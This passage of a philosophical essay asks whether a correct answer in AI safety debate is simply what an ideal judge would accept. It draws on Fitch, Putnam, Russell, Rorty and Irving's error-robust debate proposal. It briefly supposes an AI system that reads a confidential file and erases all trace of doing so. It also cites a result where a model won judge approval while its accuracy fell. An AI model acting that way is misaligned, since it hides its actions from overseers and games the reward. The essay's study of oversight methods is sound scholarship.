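8. **∀p (p → Kp).** Every truth is therefore one that somebody at some time knows.

A modest claim about what people could know implies an absurd one about what they do know. The philosopher Timothy Williamson calls this an embarrassment for certain theories of truth rather than a paradox, because it was never common sense that people could know everything.

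### The same proof for acceptance

To apply the proof to debate, let Ap mean that some judge hears argument about p without limit and settles on accepting it. On the acceptance definition, it then seems that

∀p (p → ◇Ap).

Fitch's opponents have to grant that some truth is unknown. Step 1 here needs no special example, because nobody will ever hear an unlimited argument. So for every truth p, it is also true that no judge ever accepts p after hearing an unlimited argument.

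Step 4 seems harmless, since a judge who accepts two claims together should accept each of them. The important change is in step 5, which now infers "no judge ever accepts p" from "a judge accepts that no judge ever accepts p". This inference requires acceptance to guarantee truth. It does on the acceptance definition, because any answer that a judge would finally accept is correct. The step fails on the test reading, because a judge may finally accept something false.

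With step 5, it follows that for every truth, some judge hears unlimited argument and accepts it. No judge ever hears unlimited argument, so there would be no truths.

A weaker notion of acceptance may not save the claim that a judge could accept every truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that related paradoxes arise for rational belief, even though rational belief can be false. A reasonable judge who accepts p would hardly also accept that no judge ever accepts p, so nobody could reasonably accept both, even if both were true. But the test reading doesn't require that a judge could accept every truth, so on that reading this can count as one more kind of question that debate can't answer.

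A simpler example is the claim "Nobody will ever argue about this claim for more than a thousand statements". If nobody cares enough to argue about it for that long, the claim is true. But if people did argue about it without end, the judge could count the statements and would reject the claim at the 1,001st. Under the acceptance definition, the claim is therefore incorrect even if it is true.

### Limiting which truths people could know

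The natural reply is that the imagined judge should be answering about our situation instead of the one the judge is in. Dorothy Edgington made a proposal of this kind in 1985. She distinguishes the situation in which somebody knows something from the situation the knowledge is about. People who keep a tooth can know that they would be in pain if a dentist pulled it. Similarly, people in a merely possible situation might know something about ours. Writing @p for "p is actually the case", Edgington requires only that

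@p → ◇K@p.

In another possible 1945, a secretary counts Churchill's sneezes. If she could also know that in our 1945 the number of sneezes was even and nobody counted them, her knowledge would involve no contradiction, because "nobody" refers only to people in our 1945.

Williamson asks how someone in another possible situation could think about ours in particular. If she says "actually", she means her own situation, and he argues that nothing connects her with ours. Edgington answers that such knowledge is possible where the two situations share the relevant causal history. This suits debate quite well, because we can imagine the unlimited argument branching off from the real world when somebody asks the question, so that the judge shares our history up to that moment. It works less well for claims about the future, such as the one about a thousand statements.

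The definition also doesn't recover facts whose evidence has been lost, such as how many times Churchill sneezed in 1945. A judge who branches off from our history today has no more evidence about 1945 than we do. A judge who branches off in 1945 can count the sneezes, but Churchill may catch a different cold in that branch, so the count may not match the real one.

Neil Tennant restricts the principle that people could know every truth to statements that somebody could know without contradiction, which he calls Cartesian. "The number was even, and nobody ever knows that it was" is not Cartesian, so the proof stops at step 2. Critics complain that the only reason for the restriction is to avoid the paradox. Tennant replies that philosophers who think some truths are unknowable usually mean more than a quirk of logic, and that his restricted principle is still one they can dispute. This seems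 fair, but the restriction doesn't solve the harder half of the problem for the acceptance definition, because "The number was even" is Cartesian and there is still no evidence for it.

Michael Dummett, a British philosopher who tied truth to what people can verify, proposed a stricter limit. A basic statement is true if and only if somebody could know it, and the truth of a compound statement depends on its parts. Fitch's example is compound, so it could be true even though nobody could know the whole. A version of this limit might suit debate, which also breaks a large claim into smaller ones for the judge to check. But Dummett doesn't settle whether "somebody knows that p" is basic.

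This matters because of another argument by Brogaard and Salerno, which uses no compound of Fitch's kind. It assumes that whatever somebody could know is true, as well as the reverse, and that anyone who knows something knows that they know it. Then

p → ◇Kp → ◇KKp → Kp.

If the number of sneezes was even, somebody could know that it was. That person would also know that somebody knows it. So "somebody knows it" is something a person could know, and therefore it is true. The argument starts from the possibility that somebody counted and concludes that somebody actually knows the result. The acceptance definition is also an "if and only if" claim, so it faces the same difficulty unless it specifies whose situation the judge is describing.

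### What the definition would have to give up

Even if one of these restrictions works, the coin and the sneezes remain problems. A defender of the acceptance definition can say, as Peirce did in 1905, that such questions have no correct answer, but must then give up bivalence, the principle that every statement is either true or false. A judge would accept that Churchill sneezed either an even or an odd number of times but would never accept "even" or "odd" on its own, so under the definition the whole statement is correct but neither half is.

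Some philosophers respond to Fitch's argument by changing the logic. Intuitionistic logic, which grew out of the view that mathematical truth requires a proof, does not let people infer a statement from the denial of its denial. The argument therefore stops at step 7, and nobody has to accept that every truth is known. Dummett was happy with this result. But the argument still implies that if nobody ever knows p, then p is false. So if nobody ever knows whether the number of sneezes was even, it was neither even nor not even, which is a contradiction. To avoid it, intuitionists can say that not every question gets decided, but they can't say of any particular question that nobody will ever know the answer. That restraint may make sense in mathematics, where a proof could still turn up, but it is hard to maintain about a burnt diary.

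Denying that a question has a correct answer when no argument can establish it would be particularly awkward in AI safety. Suppose an AI system reads a confidential file and then erases every trace of having done so. If no argument could now establish what happened, then on this view there would be no correct answer to whether it read the file, and the system would have made a true accusation untrue by destroying the evidence.

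Another option is to count "unknown" as the correct answer. It is often the best answer to give a user, as when debaters admit ignorance about a game that is too long to finish. It seems right for Churchill's sneezes, but "The number is unknown" implies that there was a number, and so that there is a fact the judge would not accept. In the coin example, the debaters know how the coin landed, so the answer isn't unknown to everyone. If judges rewarded "unknown" there, training would teach systems to withhold what they know. An honest debater would prefer to say "It landed heads, but I can't prove it", but the judge has no reason to reward that above the same sentence with "tails".

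The remaining option is to define correctness by a notion of truth that doesn't depend on the judge. If the coin landed heads, "heads" is then the correct answer even if no judge would accept it. There may be a compromise between this and the acceptance definition. *Truth as Sort of Epistemic* (Wright, 2000) argues for a conception of truth that evidence still constrains, but that leaves room for truths nobody could recognise. Any such compromise would have to give up the claim that the judge would accept every correct answer.

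Accepting that some truths are beyond a judge's reach also has drawbacks. It doesn't explain what truth is, and Peirce would ask what difference a fact makes if it could never affect anybody's experience. It also means that a debate-trained system could be wrong about something forever without anyone being able to find out. For past events, these drawbacks still seem much less serious than the others. Historians already live with them, and on this view a fire that destroys an archive doesn't change what happened.

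For other questions, it may be easier to accept that there is no correct answer. If a traveller would never settle between Alaska and Bali, however long the argument went on, it is not obvious that one of them must be the better holiday. Similarly, a contract whose wording leaves a case open may have no correct reading for that case. But a judge who never settles looks much the same whether the debates are missing a fact or there is no fact to find, so a developer can't tell which is true from the debates alone.

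## What a hypothetical ideal judge can define

Nobody can hear unlimited argument, so the acceptance definition depends on a judge who doesn't exist. If a verdict seems wrong, or some fact is out of the judge's reach, the definition's defenders can describe a better judge, but they have to do so without already knowing which answers are correct.

### What would need improving

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell imagine a person with all the knowledge in the world, unlimited time, and help with noticing biases. An ideal judge would also need to remember the whole argument and resist debaters who have become very persuasive through training. The designer still has to make choices about each of these improvements.

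| What to improve | What the ideal judge has | What the designer still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Time | As long as the argument takes | Whether centuries of argument may change the judge's character |
| Memory | Every statement so far | Whether the judge should feel bound by opinions formed long ago |
| Knowledge | All the relevant facts | Whether these include facts that nobody has discovered yet |
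| Bias | No prejudices or errors of reasoning | Which of the judge's leanings are errors and which are values |
| Resistance to manipulation | A verdict that only good reasons can change | When a moving story is a reason and when it is a trick |

Suppose Anna has £5,000 and asks two AI debaters whether to spend it on piano lessons for her daughter or mosquito nets for strangers. Irving and Askell list favouring one's own group among the biases that distort people's answers. If a designer treats Anna's attachment to her daughter as such a bias and removes it, the ideal Anna would probably choose the nets. Another designer might correct Anna's facts and reasoning but keep her attachments, because loving your own child more than a stranger's doesn't look like a mistake. This second ideal Anna would know just as much about malaria but might still choose the lessons.

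The earlier judges disagreed because they started from different beliefs, but these two both started as Anna and disagree because the designers changed her in different ways. To tell which designer was right, Anna would already need to know how far parents may favour their own children, which is roughly the question she was asking.

Philosophers who define a person's good by what an improved version of that person would want also choose different improvements. Loeb (1995) compares two of them. Peter Railton asks what people would want themselves to want if they had full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning. Richard Brandt asks which of their desires would survive as much criticism "by facts and logic" as possible. For example, a man might enjoy sausages but lose his taste for them if he thought hard enough about how butchers make them. His desire would fail Brandt's test,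 but Railton's informed version of him might still want him to enjoy sausages, knowing that he will never think much about how they are made.

### Describing the judge without mentioning truth

A designer could try to avoid all these decisions by requiring only that the judge be reliable, but the resulting definition would be uncontroversial and explain nothing. If an ideal judge accepts exactly the true answers, then an answer is correct when someone who accepts exactly the true answers would accept it. Wright notes that if ideal conditions are "whatever it takes" to get the facts right, even the most extreme realist can agree that truth is what people would believe under those conditions.

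To be informative, the definition has to describe the judge in other terms, such as hours of argument, documents read and the lack of any stake in the result. Wright calls such a description constructive. It starts from people's ordinary idea of good conditions for answering a question, and can include what they have learned from science about sources of error. But no such description guarantees a true verdict. A judge with no stake in the result could read everything ever written about a well and still be wrong about whether it is contaminated, because nobody had tested the water.

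The designer can add a water test to the list of what an ideal judge has. But people usually learn what belongs on the list by finding that judges who lacked it gave wrong answers, and they need some standard other than the judges' verdict to tell that those answers were wrong. So the definition is circular if "ideal" means "reliably right", and if it means anything else, the ideal judge might be wrong.

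A defender can reply that once a judge has met every standard people have for a good judgment, it makes no sense to suppose its verdict might still be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* summarises an argument for this reply. According to the argument, realists must hold either that a theory could pass every conceivable test and still be false, or that it is massively unclear what a word like "cat" refers to. Its supporters find both options absurd. Hilary Putnam, whose theorem limits what a judge can settle by revising answers, defended a similar theory of truth for about a decade before giving it up.

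### Putnam's change of view

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam proposed that "truth is an idealization of rational acceptability" (quoted in Wright), meaning that a statement is true if people would be justified in accepting it under ideal conditions for investigating it. Putnam compared these conditions to frictionless surfaces, which physicists reason about although none exists. He meant his proposal as an informal account of truth, not a formal definition, and added that nobody can be certain they have come close enough to ideal conditions.

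An ideal judge is a less useful idealization than a frictionless surface. An engineer can polish a surface, measure the remaining friction, and calculate how far a ball would roll if there were none. Nobody has a way to measure how far a judge is from ideal, or a law that predicts how the verdict would change as the judge came closer to ideal.

In 1990 Putnam denied ever having believed in a single set of conditions that would be ideal for every question, though many readers thought he had. He wrote that the ideal way to find out whether there is a chair in his study is to be in the study in good light, sober and with working eyes, and to look. He now preferred to say only that some situations are better than others for judging a particular statement.

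Letting the ideal conditions vary with the question suits AI debate in some ways. The ideal judge of a holiday may be the traveller, and the ideal judge of a computer program may be someone who can run it. But on this view, unlimited argument is ideal only for questions that people settle best by arguing, and they can better settle whether there is a chair in Putnam's study by looking.

In lectures published in 1994, Putnam went further and accepted that a statement can be true even if nobody could ever establish it. His example was Lizzie Borden, whom a Massachusetts jury acquitted in 1893 of murdering her father and stepmother. She may have killed them even if nobody can now prove it. Putnam argued that if the accusation is true, it is true only because she killed them, and that nobody thinks it mysterious that some killers are never caught. He said much the same about the claim that there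 are no intelligent extraterrestrials, which people might be unable to verify even in principle.

Wright thinks that Putnam could have accepted the Borden case without giving up the link between truth and good conditions for judging. Somebody standing in the house at the time could have seen whether she did it. That person would have thought "she is killing him", while we say "she killed him", but Wright doesn't think the change of tense matters. If I tell you that somebody is standing behind you and you turn round to check, the person is then in front of you, but it would be silly to say that you hadn't checked what I told you.

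Wright treats the extraterrestrials similarly. A person who fully understood how intelligent life arises and knew enough about what the universe contains could make a well-founded judgment. We may never be in that position because much of the universe is too far away to observe. He disagrees with the realist only about whether a person with all this information and the best possible theory could still be wrong through bad luck.

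This may save a theory of truth, but it leaves very little role for argument. The jury in the 1893 Borden trial heard the arguments. If the ideal judge of that case is somebody who was in the house when the murders happened, then the jury lacked that person's chance to observe events, which no debate can provide.

### When the judge's existence changes the answer

A definition based on an imaginary judge also runs into the conditional fallacy, the mistake of defining a fact by what would happen in circumstances that could themselves change the fact. Shope (1978) named the fallacy in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy* and found it in several theories of knowledge, in John Rawls's definition of "good" and in some theories that define morality by the reactions of an ideal observer.

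Suppose someone defined "the baby is asleep" as "if you switched on the light and looked, you would see a sleeping baby". If the light would wake the baby, then by this definition a baby sleeping in the dark is not asleep.

The definition also gives the wrong answer for "No judge ever hears unlimited argument", in the same way as it did for the claim that nobody would ever argue about that claim for more than a thousand statements. The sentence is true, but a judge who heard unlimited argument would be a counterexample and would reject it. Under the definition it is therefore false, even though its truth is why the definition needs an imaginary judge.

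A defender might object that the judge would never notice that the argument is unlimited, since even after a trillion statements the judge may still believe that it will end. But an argument that Alvin Plantinga published in 1982 does not depend on the judge noticing. *Anti-realism, Theism and the Conditional Fallacy* (Brogaard and Salerno, 2005) sets it out step by step, and one can adapt that version to debate. Let U be the statement "Some judge hears unlimited argument about some claim".

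1. Suppose that a judge heard unlimited argument about U. Then U would be true, because that judge would be an example.
2. Under the definition, a judge who hears unlimited argument about a truth accepts it. So this judge would accept U.
3. It follows, without assuming that any such judge exists, that a judge who heard unlimited argument about U would accept it.
4. Under the definition, nothing more is needed for U to be true. So some judge really does hear unlimited argument.

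Plantinga applied his argument to theories that define truth by what an ideally rational person or community would believe in ideal circumstances. He concluded that, on such a theory, ideal circumstances, including a suitably placed thinker, could not have failed to exist. Because human beings might never have existed, he thought the only sensible way to hold such a theory was to believe in God.

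Brogaard and Salerno point out that this conclusion depends on the order of two phrases. Plantinga's argument works if there is one set of circumstances that is ideal for every statement. It doesn't obviously work if, for every statement, there is some set of circumstances that is ideal for it, which is how Putnam came to put his view in 1990. They add that the statement "Conditions are ideal for finding out whether some statement is true" causes trouble either way, because it is true whenever conditions are ideal for judging it.

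On their version, the theory no longer implies that God exists, but it still implies that every possible universe contains somebody who can judge. This is hard to believe, since there could presumably have been a universe containing only gas. Some philosophers use intuitionistic logic to resist Fitch's proof, but it doesn't help here because Brogaard and Salerno never use the steps that intuitionists reject.

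Wright suspects that the fault lies in how people have written the definition. It is harmless to say that the truths are whatever an all-knowing being would believe, if there were one. But if someone writes this idea in the same form as the acceptance definition, Plantinga's argument seems to prove that an all-knowing being exists. That should not be so easy to prove, and Wright concludes that a better formula might keep the idea and avoid the proof.

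### Asking the judge about our situation

The same mistake can affect ordinary questions. Suppose a traveller who knows nothing about Bali asks whether to buy a guidebook. An ideal version of the traveller already knows everything about Bali and has no use for one. If we define the correct answer as what the ideal traveller would do, the answer is "no", which is bad advice for the real traveller.

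Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, avoids this by turning the ideal person into an adviser. He imagines an ordinary person, A, and an idealized version, A+, who has full information and reasons perfectly about how to achieve his aims. The standard is what A+ would want A to want, given A's actual circumstances. For example, a fully informed traveller doesn't need a guidebook but would want his actual self to buy one. Rosati (1995) calls theories of this kind "Ideal Advisor" accounts.

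In debate, the same repair is to have the ideal judge answer questions about *our* situation, as in Edgington's reply to Fitch. The judge could then accept without contradiction that nobody in our situation hears unlimited argument. Step 1 of the argument about U also fails, because the judge's existence in an imagined situation doesn't make U true in ours.

The exact wording matters. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) describes a counterexample from a philosophy class. A is in perfect health, and his strongest desire is to die if he ever becomes less intelligent than he used to be. A+ has the same desire but is far more intelligent than A, so he would see becoming A as a terrible decline. If asked what he would want on finding himself in A's position, A+ would say he would want to die.

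The philosopher Liz Harman suggested one solution, which is to interpret the desire as being about A and A's real circumstances, even when A+ has it. Another is to ask A+ what he wants on the assumption that he is A and always has been. The equivalent mistake with a judge would be to ask, "What would you accept if you were in our position?" A judge in our position would have our evidence and be as unsure as we are. We need to ask the judge what is true of our position instead.

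To answer that, the judge needs information about our position. A judge with only our evidence can't tell how the unrevealed coin landed, and one who knows every fact can tell only because the description of the judge already includes the answer. The repair therefore avoids the conditional fallacy but makes the definition circular again.

Railton doesn't have this problem, because he is defining what is good for a person and can take facts about coins and passports for granted. He says in the same paper that moral judgments can be true or false in "a fundamentally non-epistemic sense of truth", one that doesn't depend on what anybody could know. His adviser is therefore a better model for the vacation question than for a general definition of correctness.

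Wright repairs the definition differently, by comparing the judge's verdict with the facts in the judge's own situation. Applied to debate, his formula would be:

if a judge heard unlimited argument about p, then p would be true if and only if the judge accepted it.

This formula handles "No judge ever hears unlimited argument" correctly, because in the imagined situation the statement is false and the judge rejects it. Wright shows that the same change deals with Fitch's examples. But the formula doesn't imply anything about whether the statement is true in our situation, where no judge hears unlimited argument. Wright accepts that it is no longer an analysis of truth and regards it as a constraint, which still rules out people being wrong when they judge in sufficiently good conditions.

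Someone who holds the test reading could accept Wright's formula for some kinds of question and reject it for others. The formula seems safe enough for arithmetic. It would fail for any question on which all human judges make the same mistake and no argument corrects it.

### A mistake that every judge makes

Suppose people are too ready to believe that a new AI safety scheme will work, and no amount of argument changes this. Irving mentions this optimism as a particular worry because many organisations plan to use methods like debate to supervise AI systems that do safety research. Two debaters argue about whether a scheme would keep a powerful system under control, and after unlimited argument, every human judge would accept that it would. Under the acceptance definition, "It would work" is then the correct answer, so the judges' shared belief cannot be an error.

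Suppose a developer uses the scheme and it fails. A defender can say that the ideal judge would have heard about the failure and changed the verdict. But then the failure has corrected the judges where argument could not, and a scheme that nobody ever tries would still work by definition.

The defender could also say that an ideal judge wouldn't have the bias, which is reasonable, but somebody has to know that it is a bias. Psychologists usually find biases by comparing people's judgments with something else. They can show that two lines in an optical illusion are the same length by measuring them with a ruler, and that people are overconfident by checking how their predictions turned out. If an optimism about safety schemes survives all argument, people can discover it only by seeing what happens to the schemes.

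Shared leanings are less of a worry when there is no independent fact. If everyone would prefer warm beaches to cold ones however long they discussed it, it would be odd to call that preference a mistake. But whether the safety scheme works doesn't depend on how people feel about it, which is why the acceptance definition seems wrong in that case.

Debate researchers generally treat shared human error as a practical problem. Irving notes that Buhl and colleagues, in their safety case sketch, and the AI company Anthropic, in its research agenda, both identify it as a weak point for debate. Irving argues that if people are systematically biased, the full computation that debate is meant to match can go wrong, and even perfect training would then reproduce its mistakes.

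### Letting the opponent cross out answers

Irving's 2025 proposal assumes that people answer at most a small fraction ε of questions wrongly, and that nobody knows which ones. Alice tries to convince the judge of a claim, and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may replace the human answers to any set of questions, up to a fraction ε of the total, with any answers he likes. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when her argument would still hold if the human answers to any such set were wrong.

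For example, suppose there are 1,000 equally common questions and ε is one per cent, so Bob can change ten answers. Alice's case draws on 100 of the questions, and she needs at least 60 of the answers to go her way. If people give her 75, Bob can reduce this to 65 and she still wins, but if they give her 65, he can reduce it to 55 and she loses. Bob changes whichever answers hurt Alice most and doesn't need to know which ones people got wrong. An argument that survives his changes would therefore also survive correcting the real errors, as long as there are no more than ten.

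Like prover-estimator debate, this rule favours cables over chains, since Bob can break a chain by changing a single answer. A commenter on Irving's post raises a related difficulty. If the debate is about whether one particular computer program halts, the relevant answers are a tiny fraction of the answers about all programs. Bob might be able to change all the relevant ones, and Alice would then lose unless she could prove her claim without them.

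Much also depends on which questions count towards the total. Irving considers the questions people normally face and the questions on which trained debates end, which could be very different. Suppose people get only one normal question in a hundred wrong, but skilled debaters steer nearly every debate towards those questions. If the limit applies to normal questions, Bob can change all the answers that matter, so Alice can't mislead anyone but can't establish anything either. If it applies to the questions on which debates end, Bob can change only one answer in a hundred, even though nearly all of them are wrong.

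Bob also can't write down in advance what he would do about every possible question. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate starts. Cliff decides whether to reject the human answer to each question that comes up. The developer resets Cliff after every question so that he can't adapt to earlier ones, and tests him on a sample of questions to check that he doesn't reject too many answers. Cliff would need to work out a good strategy before hearing any of the debate. This could be very hard, and Irving doesn't yet know how to avoid it.

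Nobody knows the right value of ε either. The discussion under the post includes two suggestions for choosing it. A developer could sometimes pay a larger team of experts to answer the same questions more carefully and count how often the usual judges disagree with them. This reveals errors that come from haste or ignorance, but not errors that the experts share. Alternatively, a developer could raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, and then lower it slightly. That gives about as much protection as possible while still allowing useful work, but whether it is enough depends on how often people are wrong. If the debates are about safety schemes and people are too optimistic about nearly all of them, no ε low enough to allow useful work would cover the error.

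Other proposals are meant to show more about how judges go wrong. *Can we trust the judge?* recommends building known cognitive biases into the training of debaters and analysing verdicts with signal detection theory, which separates how well a judge can tell right answers from wrong ones from how readily the judge accepts answers. Suppose one judge accepts 84 per cent of right answers and 16 per cent of wrong ones, and another accepts 98 per cent of right answers and 50 per cent of wrong ones. On the theory's usual assumptions, they are equally good at telling the two apart, but the second accepts answers more readily. A developer who knew this could ask for stronger evidence before counting the second judge's acceptance. But calculating these percentages requires an answer key, and if the people who wrote it share the judges' mistake, the results won't reveal that mistake.

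## Whether acceptance makes an answer correct or only indicates it

If the judge in a debate would accept an answer after unlimited argument, that might be what makes the answer correct, or it might only indicate that the answer is correct. Socrates raises the same question about piety in Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*, when he asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because the gods love it.

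Both sides can agree that an ideal judge would accept every correct answer and no others. They disagree about whether the answers are correct because the judge would accept them, or the judge would accept them because they are correct. On the acceptance definition, correctness is like being money. Cowrie shells were once money because people accepted them as payment, and they stopped being money when people stopped accepting them. On the test reading, correctness is like being gold. A goldsmith accepts a coin as gold because it is gold, and it would still be gold if every goldsmith came to doubt it.

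William James, the American philosopher who popularised pragmatism, seemed to think the question was pointless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his remark that you can say an idea is useful because it is true or true because it is useful, and that "Both these phrases mean exactly the same thing." But they suggest different ways of fixing a bad idea. If a road map of Bali keeps getting travellers lost, the publisher should find out where the roads are and redraw it. The corrected map is useful because it shows where the roads are, which doesn't depend on how popular the map is.

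### The case for each reading

The best argument for defining correctness by acceptance is that nobody ever compares an answer directly with the truth. When a document or an experiment overturns a judge's verdict, people still have to accept that the document is genuine or that the experiment worked, so correcting a judge always involves persuading someone. In a 1905 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peirce argued that if truth has nothing to do with doubt and belief, it is something "of whose existence you can know nothing". He thought inquirers should say they want "a state of belief unassailable by doubt" instead. The definition also suits the aim of getting AI systems to do what people want. If everyone concerned would approve of an outcome after unlimited thought, it is odd to suppose that it could still be wrong by a standard none of them would recognise.

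Peirce's argument shows that people can check a belief only by relying on other beliefs, not that a belief's correctness depends only on other beliefs. People can check a count of the coins in a jar only by counting again, but the number of coins doesn't depend on the count. The point about approval is stronger, but it concerns what people want, and a traveller's passport may be late regardless of what anyone wants.

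On the test reading, where acceptance only indicates that an answer is correct, the answer's correctness can explain why judges agree. Suppose fifty judges hear separate debates and all conclude that a passport will not arrive before the traveller's flight. A six-week backlog at the passport office would explain this. If the answer's correctness consisted in the judges' agreement, it couldn't also explain that agreement. A defender of the acceptance definition can reply that the backlog explains the agreement, and that "correct" just means what the judges agree on. But under that definition, the traveller needs to know about the backlog rather than whether the answer is "correct".

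The test reading is also compatible with the view that truth is correspondence with reality, but doesn't require it. Somebody who holds the test reading need only say that "The passport will be late" is true if and only if the passport will be late, a formula that doesn't mention a judge. The weakness of the test reading is practical, because it gives a developer no way to apply its standard to a question that nobody can check.

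The argument for treating acceptance as a stand-in for correctness is that training needs a reward, and a theory of truth doesn't supply one. A teacher can use exam marks to decide what to teach next week without claiming that knowing algebra consists in getting good marks. Developers who disagree about truth could likewise use verdicts to build and test the same system. However, the teacher knows what the marks stand in for, and would stop relying on them if pupils started memorising the answers. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model without an opponent, the judge's approval rose while the model's accuracy fell. Developers need some idea of what approval was supposed to track before they can call that a failure.

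### Russell on "true" and "useful"

Russell (1910), in *Philosophical Essays*, attacked the view that a true belief is one that is useful to hold. His targets were the pragmatists James and F. C. S. Schiller. Most of his points also apply to defining truth as what a judge would accept, though neither James nor Schiller defined it that way.

He starts from an ambiguity in the word "means". A cloud means rain because people can infer rain from it, whereas the French word *pluie* means rain because people use it to talk about rain. If people call a belief true whenever they find it useful, then its usefulness is connected with their calling it true, as the cloud is connected with rain. It doesn't follow that they are talking about usefulness when they say "true".

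Russell then asks the reader to imagine being persuaded that it is useful to believe that other people exist, and concluding that it is true that they exist. The reader has moved from one thought to another, which would be impossible if "it is useful to believe that" and "it is true that" expressed the same thought. Similarly, a judge can think "I would accept Bali in the end" and still wonder whether Bali is the better choice, with good reason if the judge tends to give in to confident speakers.

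This argument is weaker than it looks, because two different thoughts can be about the same thing. In 1700 people thought about water without thinking about hydrogen and oxygen, but water was still made of them. A defender could therefore present the acceptance definition as a discovery about what correctness is, not as a report of what people mean by the word. But chemists could identify water before they knew what it was made of, so they could test their theory on samples of it. A similar discovery about correctness would require a way to identify correct answers without relying on what judges would finally accept.

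Russell's second argument doesn't depend on what people have in mind. He compares usefulness to a library catalogue, which is a good guide to which books the library has. He imagines a person who has compared libraries for so long that he has lost all taste for reading, and who proposes destroying the books to save the taxpayers' money. The catalogue could replace the books only if nobody wanted to read. Similarly, a traveller who asks about a passport wants to catch a flight, and adding "It will arrive on time" to a list of accepted answers doesn't get the passport sent.

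James thought that critics like Russell had misread him. He complains in *The Meaning of Truth* that they accuse him of urging people to say God exists even when God doesn't. He replies that pragmatists and their opponents both believe in existing objects and differ mostly over what to call "truth".

Button compares James's replies with Schiller's in *Other minds and God*. Schiller told James in 1908 that he couldn't see how the objective fact of Julius Caesar's death could go beyond the evidence for it, and that anything affecting the historical tradition affects Caesar's objective reality to the same extent. Taken literally, this implies that a historian who exposes a forged document can change what happened to Caesar. James instead held that the truth of a statement about Caesar depends on Caesar. He also wrote that in countless cases an idea works only because its object exists. Someone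 who holds the test reading would answer Socrates' question the same way.

Button also considers James's reply that a belief about other people is about those people, while the claim that the belief is useful is made by somebody else, who is describing the believer. Button agrees that this works when one person describes another, since "It is useful for Sigi to believe that other people exist" clearly differs from "Other people exist". But it doesn't work when people describe their own beliefs, because they can't claim to be somebody else. A judge who applies the acceptance definition to their own verdicts has the same difficulty.

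### What the judge is trying to find out

Irving and colleagues suggest instructing the judge to pick the debater who said "the most useful true thing", which treats "useful" and "true" as separate requirements. For example, "It will rain in Bali at some point this century" is true but doesn't help a traveller.

A judge who believes the acceptance definition would read "Choose the true answer" as "Choose the answer that I would accept after unlimited argument". But accepting an answer means accepting it as true. So the judge is looking for the answer they would accept as the answer they would accept, and replacing "true" with its definition again only makes the instruction longer.

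The problem is clearest at the limit. Let L be the judge's limit verdict. The instruction is to settle on the true answer, and under the definition the true answer is L. But L is whatever the judge settles on, so the instruction amounts to

choose L so that L = L.

If the judge's acceptance is what makes an answer correct, then a judge told to choose the correct answer can follow that instruction by choosing any answer. For example, a judge who always chose the answer that comes first in the alphabet would choose Alaska over Bali, and Alaska would count as correct.

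One reply is that no real judge is at the limit. After a short debate, a judge can try to predict the verdict of a much longer one, and may be wrong. People do something similar when they expect to change their minds after a night's sleep. But the prediction is worth making only if the later judge will have a good way of deciding. A later judge who asks when the passport will arrive is using the ordinary notion of truth, but if the later judge asks only what they will finally accept, the prediction is just about the judge's habits.

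Another reply, in the spirit of James, is that the judge doesn't use the definition. The judge thinks about the subject of the question, such as passports, and only an outside theorist defines the correct answer as whatever the judge would accept. This avoids the regress, but it requires the judge to aim at something other than their own acceptance. It also works only if the theorist doesn't have to decide whether to rely on the answer. A developer who does have to decide faces the same question as the judge, and can't answer it by predicting their own decision.

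A developer could also write an instruction that never mentions truth:

- **"Choose 'late' if the passport will arrive after 14 June."** This removes the word but not the idea, since the judge still has to find out about the passport. Button makes a similar point about Russell's objection, which he restates without using the word "true" at all.
- **"Choose the debater who convinced you."** Being convinced is a state of mind, so the instruction isn't circular. But judges can't become convinced by checking whether they are convinced. They have to think about the passport.
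- **"Choose the debater whose last objection nobody answered."** A judge could apply this without any view about what is true, but whoever spoke last would win. To prevent this, the judge has to ignore bad objections, and an objection to an answer is bad if it gives no reason to think that the answer is false.

A more promising instruction is for the judge to rule on the small dispute at the end of the debate, and to assume that each debater could have defended any statement the opponent let pass. This explains the verdict in a long debate by what would happen in a shorter one, and that in turn by one shorter still. Unlike the regress, this series ends. When no statements remain, the judge makes a best guess about the final dispute, such as which version of a library a program uses, and the instruction works because that guess is about the program rather than the judge.

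### Rorty's warning and Price's friction

Rorty suggested avoiding these problems by no longer defining truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his early description of truth as "what our peers will, ceteris paribus, let us get away with saying", a phrase he later admitted was provocative. By his own account, he swung between reducing truth to justification and saying very little about truth. When he took the second view, he kept the word "true" for a few everyday purposes, namely to generalise ("everything you said is true"), to praise, and to warn that a justified claim might not be true.

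A developer could follow Rorty by recording each verdict as "justified to this judge" with a warning that it might not be true. The judge's instruction would then be about justification, so the regress wouldn't arise. For Rorty, the warning expresses only "the banal thought that we might be wrong", for instance because somebody may raise a new objection. Knowles (2026) describes Rorty as holding that attempts to reduce truth to justification are futile, but that truth is not a norm or goal of inquiry either.

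Huw Price, a philosopher whose outlook is otherwise close to Rorty's, disagrees with him about the norm of truth. People can go wrong by asserting what they don't believe or what they lack good evidence for. Price thinks these two faults aren't enough to make sense of disagreement. Suppose Alice says a passport will be late because the office has emailed her about a backlog. Bob says it will be on time because the tracking page shows that the office has printed it. Both are sincere and have good evidence. If sincerity and evidence were all that mattered, neither would have done anything wrong, and according to Price their opinions would "simply slide past one another". Under a norm of truth, at least one of them is mistaken, even before anybody knows which. This gives them a reason to compare the email with the tracking page. Price calls this effect "convenient friction".

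Competing for a reward is enough to make AI debaters disagree without a norm of truth, but developers need that norm when judges disagree. Suppose Alice and Bob debate whether a passport is late, and one judge rules for Alice while another rules for Bob. A record of who justified what to whom contains no conflict, since Alice convinced one judge and Bob convinced the other. If "true" meant "what my judge would accept", Alice and Bob would not even be contradicting each other. The developer has a reason to look for a mistake only because the passport can't be both late and on time.

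Rorty could reply that practical needs supply enough friction, since the traveller has to decide whether to book the flight. But having to decide doesn't explain why the traveller should look for more evidence first, when tossing a coin would be quicker.

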